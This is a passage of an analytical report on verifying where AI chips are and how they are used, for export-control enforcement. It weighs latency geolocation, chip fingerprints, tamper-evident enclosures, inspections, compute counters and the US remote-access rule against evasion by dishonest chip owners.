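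Methods that try to pinpoint a chip have further weaknesses. Brass and Aarne cite simulations by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which owners added delay to move a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. They also cite Jiang and colleagues (2021), who shifted the apparent position by about 700 km by manipulating a third of the landmarks. Added delay can't help a chip pass a fixed time limit, but a compromised landmark can report a false time. The regulator should therefore want fast replies to more than one landmark before it clears a site.

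### What the GPU adds to the delay

The GPU has no internet connection of its own, so a challenge arrives at the host machine's network card and passes through the operating system and the driver before reaching the GPU. The signed reply goes back the same way. The landmark times the whole exchange, so all of these steps count towards the processing time p.

Each millisecond of processing that the landmark can't subtract from the measured delay adds 100 km to the fibre bound and 150 km to the vacuum bound. If the host and GPU together took 10 ms, the chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur would exceed its 9 ms of slack and fail the 12 ms threshold. If they took 100 ms, the vacuum bound would grow by 15,000 km, and the check would be useless almost anywhere.

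Neither the original IAPS report nor the later outline gives a measured signing time for a GPU. Until someone measures it, the published accuracy figures mean little for a signed check. A short delay does no harm in the usual start-up check, so Nvidia had little reason to make signing fast or its timing consistent.

The landmark can subtract even a long signing time if it is always the same. If a GPU model always takes between 20 and 23 ms to sign, the landmark can safely subtract 20 ms, which leaves up to 3 ms unexplained, or 450 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. If it subtracted the midpoint of 21.5 ms instead, a chip that signed in 20 ms could look up to 225 km closer than it is, and a smuggled chip might pass. The minimum also has to hold at any clock speed the owner can set.

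The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* also separates network delay from the delay of the cryptographic handshake, to try to avoid false alarms from congestion. The IAPS outline proposes keeping the shortest of about 20 replies, which helps with both kinds of delay. If signing times vary at random, the GPU will sign some of those replies in close to its shortest time.

A better protocol could take the signature out of the timed step. The GPU and the landmark would first agree on a shared secret. The GPU would then answer the timed challenge with a short code computed from the secret and the nonce, which takes much less computation than a signature. It would sign a record of the exchange afterwards. The secret would have to stay inside the GPU, since a host that knew it could answer by itself. The protocol would need new firmware, and the trip through the host would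 still take time.

### How accurate the published methods are

The accuracy of published results ranges from under 10 km to thousands of kilometres. Much of the difference comes from the number of landmarks and the distance to the nearest one. The IAPS outline cites Kohls and colleagues (2022) for Europe and Sheng and colleagues for the United States. Brass and Aarne cite Ma and colleagues (2023) for the best figure. Alpay and Alpay tested rented data-centre GPUs.

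| Test | Landmarks | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Excellent distribution and coverage | Median error under 10 km |
| Kohls and colleagues, Europe | 80, from a network of 3,500 nodes | Within 100 km |
| Sheng and colleagues, United States | 450 | Similar to the European result |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the declared site |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site |

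A median error under 100 km means that at least half of the estimates were within 100 km of the true location, but the rest may have been much further off. A regulator needs to know how large those other errors were, because they could place a compliant owner's chip in the wrong country. These results also don't show how well the methods work against an owner who has a private line and a reason to cheat.

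The tests on the two rented GPUs show how much landmark density affects the precision of a location estimate. Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices at published locations. The device nearest the B200 got a reply in 0.79 ms, so the chip was at most 79 km away by fibre. The nearest reliable device to the V100, an older Nvidia chip, was further away and gave a limit of 298 km. In both tests, the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried.

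Another of their tests did much worse. They timed connections from a rented machine, declared to be in Sofia, to 48 fixed reference points around the world, but only 30 gave usable times. The tightest limit placed the machine within 3,168 km of a reference point, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. With so few useful reference points, a regulator could do little more than tell which continent a chip is on.

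All of these tests timed ordinary network replies. In the B200 test, the host replied from an open port, and the GPU was not involved in the timed exchange. The results therefore show how well the network part of a location check can work under good conditions.

CAIS Action Fund says that timing can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). The B200 result shows that this is possible with a dense network of landmarks. But light takes only 0.8 ms to travel 80 km through fibre and back, so any detours and unexplained signing time would also have to fit within that. The claim is optimistic for most of the world. The anti-smuggling check also needs less precision in a place like Kuala Lumpur, where an error of several hundred kilometres would do no harm.

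### Accuracy and cost

Improving accuracy mostly requires adding more landmarks. Mulligan says previous research indicates that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer reports a more recent IAPS estimate that is consistent with this.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, gives the fullest comparison with other methods. It found that timing and physical inspection were the two best ways to verify location, and it recommends combining them. There is good reason to do so, because a fast reply can clear a site without the expense of a visit, but only a visit can settle what a persistently slow reply means.

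The number of inspections needed depends on the landmarks. In the invented example of 1,000 data centres, cutting the failure rate of honest sites from 50% to 5% would save 441 investigations. If 20 more landmarks achieved this, they would cost $500,000 a year at the IAPS rate of roughly $25,000 each, or about $1,100 for each investigation avoided. Sending an official to Malaysia to read serial numbers would probably cost more. Near Gdańsk, however, extra landmarks may not be enough, however many are added, and the money would be better spent on the visit.

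## Ways to tie an answer to one physical chip

A fast reply shows that a device near the landmark answered, but if the owner has copied the GPU's device key, that device may not be the GPU. Some researchers propose backing up the key with a measurement of the silicon itself, while others propose putting the chip in a case that its owner cannot open without being detected. A regulator can also send someone to check the chip in person.

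A hardware fingerprint is a measurable trait that distinguishes one chip from another and results from random variation in manufacturing. *CPU-Auth* (2026) defines a good fingerprint as unique, meaning two devices are unlikely to share one, and stable, meaning neither time nor deliberate interference changes it. A location check also requires that nobody can produce the fingerprint after the chip has been moved away.

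### A race between the chip's processors

In May 2026, Tee and Happel proposed a fingerprint that needs only software. An H200, a later chip from the H100's generation, contains 132 processors called streaming multiprocessors. In each round, every processor waits briefly, then adds one to a shared counter and records the number it found there. Only one processor can change the counter at a time, so the first to arrive records the lowest number. After many rounds, the software joins the records into one long list, which differs from chip to chip because the order of arrival does.

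The program takes a seed, a number chosen by the verifier, to stop an owner from replaying an old list. The seed sets the waiting times and picks the thread that runs in each processor, so a different seed gives a different list.

1. Before the chip is sold, somebody runs the program on it with many random seeds and stores the results.
2. Later, a landmark sends the chip one of those seeds, which it has never used with that chip before.
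3. The chip runs the race and returns its list.
4. The verifier compares the list with the stored results for that seed, and checks how long the reply took.

The verifier can use each seed only once per chip, so it needs many of them. In their test, Tee and Happel registered each seed with eight runs of about 2.9 seconds each. At that rate, registering enough seeds for three years of weekly checks would take about an hour per chip, and registering enough for daily checks would take about seven hours.

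Nobody registered the GPUs already in data centres before they were sold. The program would run on them, but the verifier would first have to be sure which chip it was registering. To identify the chip, it could rely on the device key just once or send an inspector.

Happel works at TamperSec, which develops secure enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on LessWrong. The company could gain from doubts about stored keys, but a fingerprint that worked without an enclosure would compete with its product.

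### What a test on 24 chips can show

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through Vast.ai, a marketplace for GPU time. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, or 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks. To match a check to a chip, they added up the differences between its list of numbers and each registered list, then picked the registered list with the smallest total.

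A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Using the better match from two runs raised the figure to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%. In another test of eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

Picking the right chip out of 24 is a good result for a first attempt, but a regulator already knows which chip is supposed to be answering and instead has to decide whether the list is close enough to accept. Lists from the same chip occasionally varied a lot, so a cut-off loose enough to pass every honest owner might also let another chip pass.

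The sample of 24 chips is also tiny compared with a fleet of millions. It contains only 276 pairs, so even if the test could tell every pair apart, it could not rule out that about 1% of all pairs are confusable. The confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty, because they come from repeated runs on the same 24 chips. In a fleet of a million, a 1% rate would give each chip about 10,000 lookalikes, and a smuggler who kept one H200 in Malaysia could pass it off as any of about ten in every thousand shipped to Shenzhen. The smuggler would still have to leave a real H200 behind, which is much more expensive than a small computer with a stolen key.

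Tee and Happel also say they have not established that the fingerprint survives years of use, transport, loss of power and a range of temperatures. If it drifts, the verifier might be able to correct for the change or register each chip under several conditions, which would lengthen registration. Nor have they shown that an owner couldn't simulate the chip. Two seeds give different lists, but someone who has seen thousands of lists from a chip might still be able to predict the next one.

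They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had learned to simulate one could not count on facing it again. The registrar would have to run the reserve programs before releasing the chip, or register the chip again later.

### The cost of a slow answer

Each run takes 2.9 seconds, which is a bigger problem for a remote check than the accuracy. If the running time varies by 1%, the landmark's timing is uncertain by 29 ms, which makes the chip's distance uncertain by about 2,900 km if the signal travels by fibre, or 4,350 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

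Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, and a round trip over straight fibre takes about 25 ms. A relay in Kuala Lumpur with a nearly direct line could therefore pass the seed to the real GPU in Shenzhen and return a genuine fingerprint. The extra delay could fall within the normal variation, in which case the verifier would identify the chip correctly but wrongly place it in Malaysia.

Tee and Happel recognise this danger but do not report how much the running time varied. To keep the slack to 300 km, the verifier would have to know the running time to within 3 ms, or about 0.1%. Keeping the fastest of several replies would reduce random variation, but it would not help against an owner who overclocked the GPU or rewrote the program to finish 1% sooner, because the time saved could offset a relay's delay in every reply. A race with fewer rounds would take less time but give the verifier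 less to compare, and nobody has published how short it can be.

The problem remains if the landmark times a quick message and requests the fingerprint afterwards, because a decoy could answer the message itself and forward the fingerprint request to the GPU in Shenzhen.

### Topology certificates for rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its declared site. They designed their June 2026 method for customers who rent a GPU and cannot get an attestation from Nvidia, but want to know whether the GPU is the model they are paying for and whether the provider has swapped it for another.

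Their program measures how long each streaming multiprocessor takes to read from different regions of memory. Some multiprocessors are further from a given region than others, or connect to it by a slower route, so the results form a map of delays across the chip. The program summarises the map and computes hashes of the summary, its own code and settings, and the network measurements. Together these make up a small file called a topology certificate, which a verifier can check without a GPU.

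The tests covered five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200 and two workstation or consumer models, the RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090. The map was very stable. Over six hours at full load on the RTX 5090, the typical delay for one processor changed by 0.09 clock cycles, about 0.025% of the average. The maps also revealed the type of chip. The V100's memory behaved as a single unit, the H200's processors split into two groups of 66, and the B200's split into two groups of 74, one on each of the chip's two pieces of silicon.

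The evidence that a map identifies one particular chip is much weaker. Alpay and Alpay report 100% accuracy in telling two GPUs apart, but these were an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of processors. They acknowledge this and leave the harder case of two GPUs of the same model to other research.

In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured how long each of the 142 processors on an L40, a data-centre GPU, took to read from the chip's shared cache, then repeated the test on a second L40. The averages were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles. The pattern across processors differed, with a correlation of only 0.63 between the two chips, and a classifier told them apart every time.

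Comparing two chips cannot establish how often a third would resemble one of them. Alpay and Başaran think the difference probably comes partly from manufacturing variation and partly from which processors Nvidia has disabled, since each L40 uses 142 of the 144 on the silicon. There are only 10,296 possible disabled pairs, so if the pair accounted for most of the difference, a fleet of a million L40s would contain about a hundred chips with each one.

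The fine detail of the map also depends on how busy the chip is. A classifier trained on an idle L40 to recognise individual processors was right 99.2% of the time on the idle chip but only 8.5% of the time under load. Retraining raised that to 91.4%. A regulator would need to register chips under the same conditions in which it planned to check them. The L40 may also be an easier case than the H100, because the average delay per processor was roughly uniform on the H100 in earlier measurements that Alpay and Başaran cite.

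In their results, a simple model with two numbers for each processor and two for each cache location tested explained 98% of the variation in the L40's map. If similar delays largely decide the order of arrival on an H200, an owner might be able to measure them before shipping the chip and simulate the race afterwards. Nobody has published an attempt, and it is one of the first things a tester should try.

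A topology certificate has a more basic weakness against an owner. As Alpay and Alpay describe it, the certificate contains no fresh challenge, so an owner could record the map once and resubmit it with a little noise added. The landmarks also time the host's network replies separately from the map, and hashing both sets of measurements together does not prove that they came from the same place. A machine in Malaysia could answer the landmarks while the GPU in China supplied the map. Alpay and Alpay argue that the map stops a relay because the relay can't reproduce it, but in this case the relay would not need to.

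Alpay and Alpay say that the certificate does not prove the firmware is sound and cannot stop a host from cutting the power or refusing to run the program. They also say it works for cooperative hosts and does not replace the chipmaker's attestation where a TEE is available.

Another proposal uses tiny rounding errors in a GPU's arithmetic. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), these errors identify the model of GPU but not the individual chip. This would expose a cheaper model used as a decoy, but a smuggler could keep one H200 in Malaysia and use it to generate the answers expected from any number of H200s in China.

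### Keys derived from physical variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF) also relies on manufacturing variation, but the chip turns the measurement into a secret key instead of sending it to the verifier. The most common kind measures the chip's memory cells. The chip derives the key only when needed, so an attacker who scans a switched-off chip finds no stored key to copy.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that the key still has to pass through the chip's wiring whenever the chip uses it. An attacker with fine probes or a laser might read it there, so a physical unclonable function (PUF) would remove only one way of stealing the key. A PUF would also normally need circuits that the chipmaker had designed in, which makes it an option only for future GPUs.

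The key can instead come from the case around the chip. Engineers would embed a conductive mesh in the case wall and derive the key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting or drilling through the wall would change those properties, so the module inside could no longer produce the right key. O'Gara and colleagues stress that the ordinary memory-based method does not protect the rest of the chip in this way. The enclosure needs no battery, and engineers could fit it around a GPU already in service. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key might take seconds, so the module would also need faster sensors to catch an attack while it was running.

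### Tamper-evident and tamper-responding enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector quickly see whether someone has opened it. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and constant video surveillance, and Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt, especially as data centres usually have cameras. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but it would be hard to open and reseal a large share of a data centre's GPUs without anyone noticing.

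In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the American AI safety organisation MIRI suggests a seal that would be harder to forge. The verifier would set its equipment in clear resin full of reflective particles and record their positions. To hide a break in the resin, the owner would have to put every particle back in the same place.

A verifier can fit seals like these to GPUs that are already installed, but the seals don't reveal earlier tampering. An owner who extracted the device key before the verifier fitted the seal could keep using the copy afterwards. When fitting the seal, the verifier would therefore have to add a module with its own new key or register the GPU by some other means.

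A tamper-responding module acts by itself when its sensors detect a change in the electrical resistance or capacitance of the enclosure's wall, or in the way radio waves travel inside it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a module that erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign claims, when someone tries to open the enclosure. The chip could then no longer pass a location check, though it might still be able to train models. Designers could also have the module destroy the GPU by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses built into the chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes trials of a cruder method on an older Nvidia P100, with mixed results.

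For decades, banks and governments have used tamper-responding modules to guard cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the American standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find it hard to say what each attack would cost.

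These modules protect small processors, whereas a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or cooling liquid through without letting tools in. The sensors also need a battery for when the power is off. Repairs are difficult too. Enclosing a whole rack is easier than enclosing each GPU, but technicians will want to open the rack when one GPU fails, and an attacker who gets in can reach all of them. False alarms are another problem. If each enclosure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in a year, a site with 10,000 enclosures would have about ten a year, and each could erase the keys of a GPU that nobody had touched.

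Engineers could fit such an enclosure to installed GPUs, but Petrie and Aarne caution that an attacker may find it easier to separate added hardware from the GPU. The separated module could still prove that it was in Malaysia after the GPU had been moved elsewhere.

### Spot inspection

An inspector can confirm where a chip is without relying on a remote signal, but must check more than the label. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the indictment in the Super Micro case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026), the accused allegedly kept thousands of empty dummy servers in South-East Asia to fool inspectors. Camera footage showed workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from the real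 servers to the dummies.

An inspector who only read serial numbers could have checked every dummy without noticing anything wrong. Switching on a few servers and having their GPUs sign a nonce would have exposed them. The owner had an excuse for leaving the dummies off, since they were supposedly waiting for customers to install them, so inspectors would need the right to power up stored equipment.

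Inspectors can examine a random sample of devices instead of all of them. MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one bad device in a random sample of n as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of devices that are bad. If half the servers are dummies, a sample of five has a 97% chance of including one. If 5% are dummies, a 95% chance requires a sample of 59. The formula assumes that the inspector chooses the sample and that the examination always detects a dummy.

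If a regulator suspected that an owner had hidden a small computer with a stolen key inside a dummy, it could have the server opened or X-rayed and compare the result with a known good example. It could also take a GPU away and dismantle it. The MIRI post, which is about treaties between rival states, argues that dismantling would deter even elaborate deception but leaves open whether inspectors would always succeed.

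The race fingerprint is better suited to these visits than to remote checks. An inspector can disconnect the server from the network before sending the seed, so the server can't relay it to a chip elsewhere and the 2.9-second response time doesn't matter. Two runs on each of 59 GPUs would take less than six minutes of computing.

### The options compared

| Method | New silicon needed in the GPU? | What the verifier has to assume | Evidence so far |
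|---|---|---|---|
| Stored device key | No, recent data-centre GPUs have one | Nobody has copied the key | In commercial use, but Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
| Race fingerprint | No | The owner cannot simulate the chip or, in a remote check, speed up the race | 24 H200s, with 98.8% accuracy from one run and 100% from two |
| Topology certificate | No | The owner runs the program honestly and sends a new result | Five GPUs of different models, plus a separate test of a similar map on two L40s |
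| Key from the chip's variation | Normally yes | Nobody can read the key while the chip is using it | In use on other kinds of chip |
| Key from the enclosure's variation | No, but a new case and module | Nobody can get through the wall without changing the key, or detach the GPU | A research design, not yet adapted to AI chips |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | No | Inspectors visit and can recognise a forged seal | Long use on nuclear materials, with some seals defeated |
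| Tamper-responding module | No, unless it has to blow fuses inside the GPU | The sensors react before an attacker reaches the key | Commercial modules for small processors, not for AI chips |
| Spot inspection | No | Inspectors choose the sample and test the hardware itself | Smugglers allegedly prepared thousands of dummies to pass label checks |

For GPUs already in service, the cheapest improvement is to use the device key for frequent remote checks and the race fingerprint for occasional visits. To pass both, an owner would have to extract the key and simulate the silicon, which require different skills. Inspectors would have to register the chips on the first visit, at about four minutes each for ten seeds, but many GPUs could run the program at once. Until somebody has tested the fingerprint on chips with at least a year of use, an inspector should treat a mismatch as a reason to open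 the server, not as proof that the owner has swapped the chip.

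## What a chip can attest about its use

A GPU in Malaysia can pass every location check without spoofing its location, even if its owner rents it over the internet to a company in China. The customer uploads its data, trains a model and downloads the result while the chip stays in Malaysia.

For a long time, American export rules largely did not restrict this kind of renting. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The agency changed its position in November 2026.

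### The remote-access rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

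The rule also covers chips already exported. If a data centre later starts serving such companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, and centres already doing so have 90 days to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

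The threshold limits how much capacity a customer can rent at once, but not how much computation the customer performs over time. A Chinese company that rented 740 H100s without a licence could perform 10^25 operations in a little over five months at full speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than that has high-impact capabilities.

To comply, exporters have to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for companies in restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A chip cannot attest who ultimately owns a customer, but it might help to show how much capacity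 the customer received, or whether a supposed recommender system was really a language model in training.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has said it will implement the rule. But for export compliance, Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify the location and identity of its products, so information about their use has to come from the customer records.

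### Five claims about use

O'Gara and colleagues divide usage attestation into compute accounting (how much work a chip did), workload classification (what kind of work it was) and detailed verification of a model or its training data. The claims a regulator might want can be roughly ranked by difficulty.

| Claim | What the GPU's report supplies today | What the CPU's confidential virtual machine must supply | What is missing |
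|---|---|---|---|
| The chip was on | A signed reply to a new nonce, for that moment only | A log of the time between replies | A signed record of running hours |
| It did at most N operations | The model of chip, and so its top speed | A record of when the GPU was in use | A signed counter that the owner cannot reset |
| It ran this program | Measurements of Nvidia's firmware and driver | Hashes of the software loaded at launch | Evidence of what the GPU executed afterwards |
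| It took part in this cluster | Optionally, its connections to nearby switches | Authenticated links to the virtual machines on other servers | Proof that the list of chips is complete |
| It did not train a large model | Nothing directly | A record of every program that used the GPU | An account of all the chip's time, and a reliable way to recognise training |

Regulators will more often want to know that a chip was off or idle, and a missing reply cannot show that.

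### Counting operations

A regulator can put a ceiling on a chip's work without any help from the chip. The maximum is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed and by the time available. For 1,024 H100s running for 30 days at 10^15 operations per second each, that is

1,024 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.65 × 10^24 operations.

An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a careful regulator would double the ceiling to 5.3 × 10^24 operations. That is still only about half the European threshold and about 5% of the 10^26 in the Biden administration's reporting rule. If the regulator is sure that the owner had only those chips, and only for that month, it can rule out a training run that reaches either threshold.

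The ceiling is much less useful for the largest developers. O'Gara and colleagues mention training clusters of more than 100,000 H100s, which could reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. Almost any month of ordinary business would leave enough time for such a run, so the regulator would need to know how heavily the developer had actually used the chips.

A signed activity counter would supply that figure. If the 1,024 GPUs had averaged 40% of their top speed, their counters would record about 1.06 × 10^24 operations in total. The verifier would send each chip a new nonce at the start and end of the month, receive a signed reading each time, and subtract the first reading from the second. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters to count the operations and monotonic counters to store the totals. A monotonic counter can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off,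 so an owner could not erase the record of a month's work by restarting the machine.

The H100 already measures much of what a regulator would want to know. According to Ansari, its performance counters track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. But Nvidia made them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. The February 2026 study *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* warns that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress such counters. Nvidia disables the H100's counters in confidential mode, so an owner today can offer a verifier either activity counts or the protection of the TEE, but not both.

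Ansari describes two designs that would count work in dedicated hardware. In Petrie's design, thousands of small security blocks across the chip each keep an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This design would be easier to protect physically, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari rates both on-chip metering and workload attestation as requiring research.

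A meter may not need a full TEE. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a secure meter and a small cryptographic module to sign its readings might be enough, which would avoid the extra encryption that can slow a TEE. The connection between the meter and the module would also need protection, because the module would sign any reading it received, including a false one.

Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether they were used for training or for inference, which is the use of a finished model to produce answers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and inference takes about two. A count of 10^24 operations could mean that a company trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens, or that it ran a finished model of that size on about 7 trillion tokens.

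### Which program the GPU ran

The GPU's measurements cover Nvidia's software, so evidence about the customer's program has to come from the confidential virtual machine on the CPU. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) gives a detailed example. In that system, the CPU's attestation covers the virtual machine's image, the hashes of the packaged programs it may run, and the commands that start them. The program that serves the AI model starts only after a built-in check confirms that the GPU is in the production version of confidential mode and has a valid attestation.

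A regulator could use the same arrangement. It would examine the serving software once, approve its hash, and rely on that software to refuse any GPU that failed the check. The owner could not swap in a training program undetected, because the hash would change. This works well for a fixed service but poorly for a research cluster, where engineers change their code every day and someone would have to approve each version.

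Few customers can get this kind of evidence from the big AI services. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, notes that Google and Amazon sell TEE-protected computing, but that neither offers it through its main service for querying AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any confidential inference. The review estimates that companies could meet a requirement for it within two to three years by adapting their existing infrastructure.

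A launch-time hash also does not cover what happens after launch. The CPU sends the GPU many small programs, called kernels, and the GPU's standard software does not check that each one is the kernel the application intended. An owner might give an approved program input chosen to exploit a bug and make the program run something else.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to catch this, built by a team most of whom work at Nvidia. The system records the path a program takes through its code on both the CPU and the GPU. It also checks each kernel against a list of those allowed at that point in the program, and checks the settings used to launch it. When the researchers reproduced a published attack that hijacks code running on a GPU, WarpGuard detected it. A trustworthy record of kernels would help a regulator tell training from serving, because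 training needs kernels that adjust the model's parameters and a program that only serves a model should not need them.

WarpGuard does not yet provide that record. It was designed for robots and tested on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer. It also relies on the operating system and the GPU driver being trustworthy, though an owner normally controls both. The CPU could attest both if they ran inside a confidential virtual machine, but the WarpGuard experiments did not try this. A data-centre GPU running a large model would also produce far more activity to trace.

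All these claims about programs depend on the CPU's protections. The telemetry study cites TEE.fail, a 2025 attack that broke such protections cheaply with a device on the server's memory bus. An owner has the access this attack requires, and could forge a CPU attestation that the approved serving program was running while the GPU was actually training a model.

### Which chips worked together

Servers commonly hold eight H100s each, so the cluster in the example would have 128 servers, each with its own CPU attestation. The verifier would have to establish that all 128 belonged to the same job and that no other servers were part of it. Depending on the GPU generation, Nvidia's protection can now cover several GPUs in one virtual machine, but it doesn't extend beyond a single server.

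Most components have information about only part of a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a server's CPU can identify its own connections but may have no data on the network as a whole, and that a switch can detect only its neighbours. Management software has data on the whole cluster, which an operator could share, but a dishonest operator could edit it first.

One proposal is to encrypt all the traffic that leaves each GPU. Chips without the right keys could not take part in the job, so a record of which chips received keys would also list the cluster's members. A weaker alternative would have the chips challenge one another at random times.

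An owner could try to get round this by splitting the 1,024 GPUs into two supposedly separate clusters of 512. Each would train on different data, and a few compromised devices would pass averaged updates between them. Every counter could be accurate, but each cluster would report only half the operations. A regulator that added up all of one owner's chips would still get the right total, but it might not think to do so if the owner had rented each half from a different cloud company.

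Training a model across separate sites is becoming easier as training methods need less communication. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The remote-access rule has a similar difficulty because it treats data centres as linked only if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer who rented 700 H100s in each of several unconnected centres might stay under the threshold in all of them.

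### Recognising training

To support a claim that a chip did not train a large model, a verifier needs a way to recognise training. Training tends to keep many chips running close to full speed for weeks and to produce regular bursts of traffic between them. Ansari cites classifiers that used measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

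Nobody in those tests was trying to disguise their workload. An owner could add pointless calculations to disturb the pattern or spread the work over several data centres, and Ansari found no systematic test of how well the classifiers would work against such tactics. Reinforcement learning makes classification harder still, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like inference.

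A sensor on the power supply would not rely on the GPU's own reports. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. More recently, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current drawn by an H200 during training, inference and other work, including some training hidden in work declared as serving. This is the right kind of test for catching an evasive owner, but a single GPU is much easier to measure than a building full of them.

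Another approach checks the training that a developer has declared. The chips save snapshots of the model as it learns, and a verifier reruns a few sections of the training to see whether one snapshot leads to the next. Ansari rates this as requiring research. If it worked, it could show that a developer trained one model as described, but it couldn't rule out a second model somewhere else.

The definition of a "large" model also leaves room for evasion. Ansari lists ways to make a model more capable without exceeding a limit on training operations, including fine-tuning an existing model, training a small model to imitate a bigger one, and using more computation when the model answers. Even an accurate count of training operations would not catch any of these.

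### The completeness problem

A TEE can attest only to what ran inside it. An owner could run an approved program in confidential mode for 20 days, then switch the mode off and train a forbidden model for ten, and the attestations from the 20 days would still be genuine. Or the owner could enrol 1,024 GPUs in the scheme and train the model on another 1,024 that the regulator does not know about.

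A regulator can deal with gaps in an enrolled chip's record by assuming the chip ran at full speed throughout them. If the records of the 1,024 H100s cover 29 of the 30 days, the chips could have done at most 8.8 × 10^22 operations on the missing day at the 16-bit speed, which is too few to matter for a limit of 10^25. If ten days are missing, the figure is 8.8 × 10^23. Honest owners would have a reason to keep their records continuous, since every unexplained hour would count against them.

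Frequent challenges alone would not make the record continuous, because an owner could switch modes between them. However, changing the mode requires a GPU reset, which destroys the keys that the GPU shares with the virtual machine. In principle, attested software in the virtual machine could therefore report that the same session had lasted from one challenge to the next, and any break would appear as a gap in the record.

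O'Gara and colleagues suggest making chips that can run programs only in the TEE. They propose this for security, because such a chip would not have to keep trusted and untrusted programs apart, but it would also stop users from working with the protection switched off. The loss of speed might be tolerable, judging by Nvidia's own Blackwell measurements. But the verifier would not know what the programs were doing. A forbidden training run can use a TEE too, and the encryption would hide it from the cloud company.

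A hardware meter that ran in every mode would work better for compute accounting, because its total would include all the work even if the owner switched confidential mode on and off.

Neither measure helps with chips outside the scheme, for which the regulator needs sales records, inspections or other evidence from outside the GPUs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A verifier could later rerun some of the recorded requests on a separate cluster and check that the answers matched. The device would not stop a secret training run inside the building, but it would make it hard to send the finished model out over the network. Somebody would still have to check that nobody had hidden a second connection or carried out a disk.

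### Measuring use without trusting the chip

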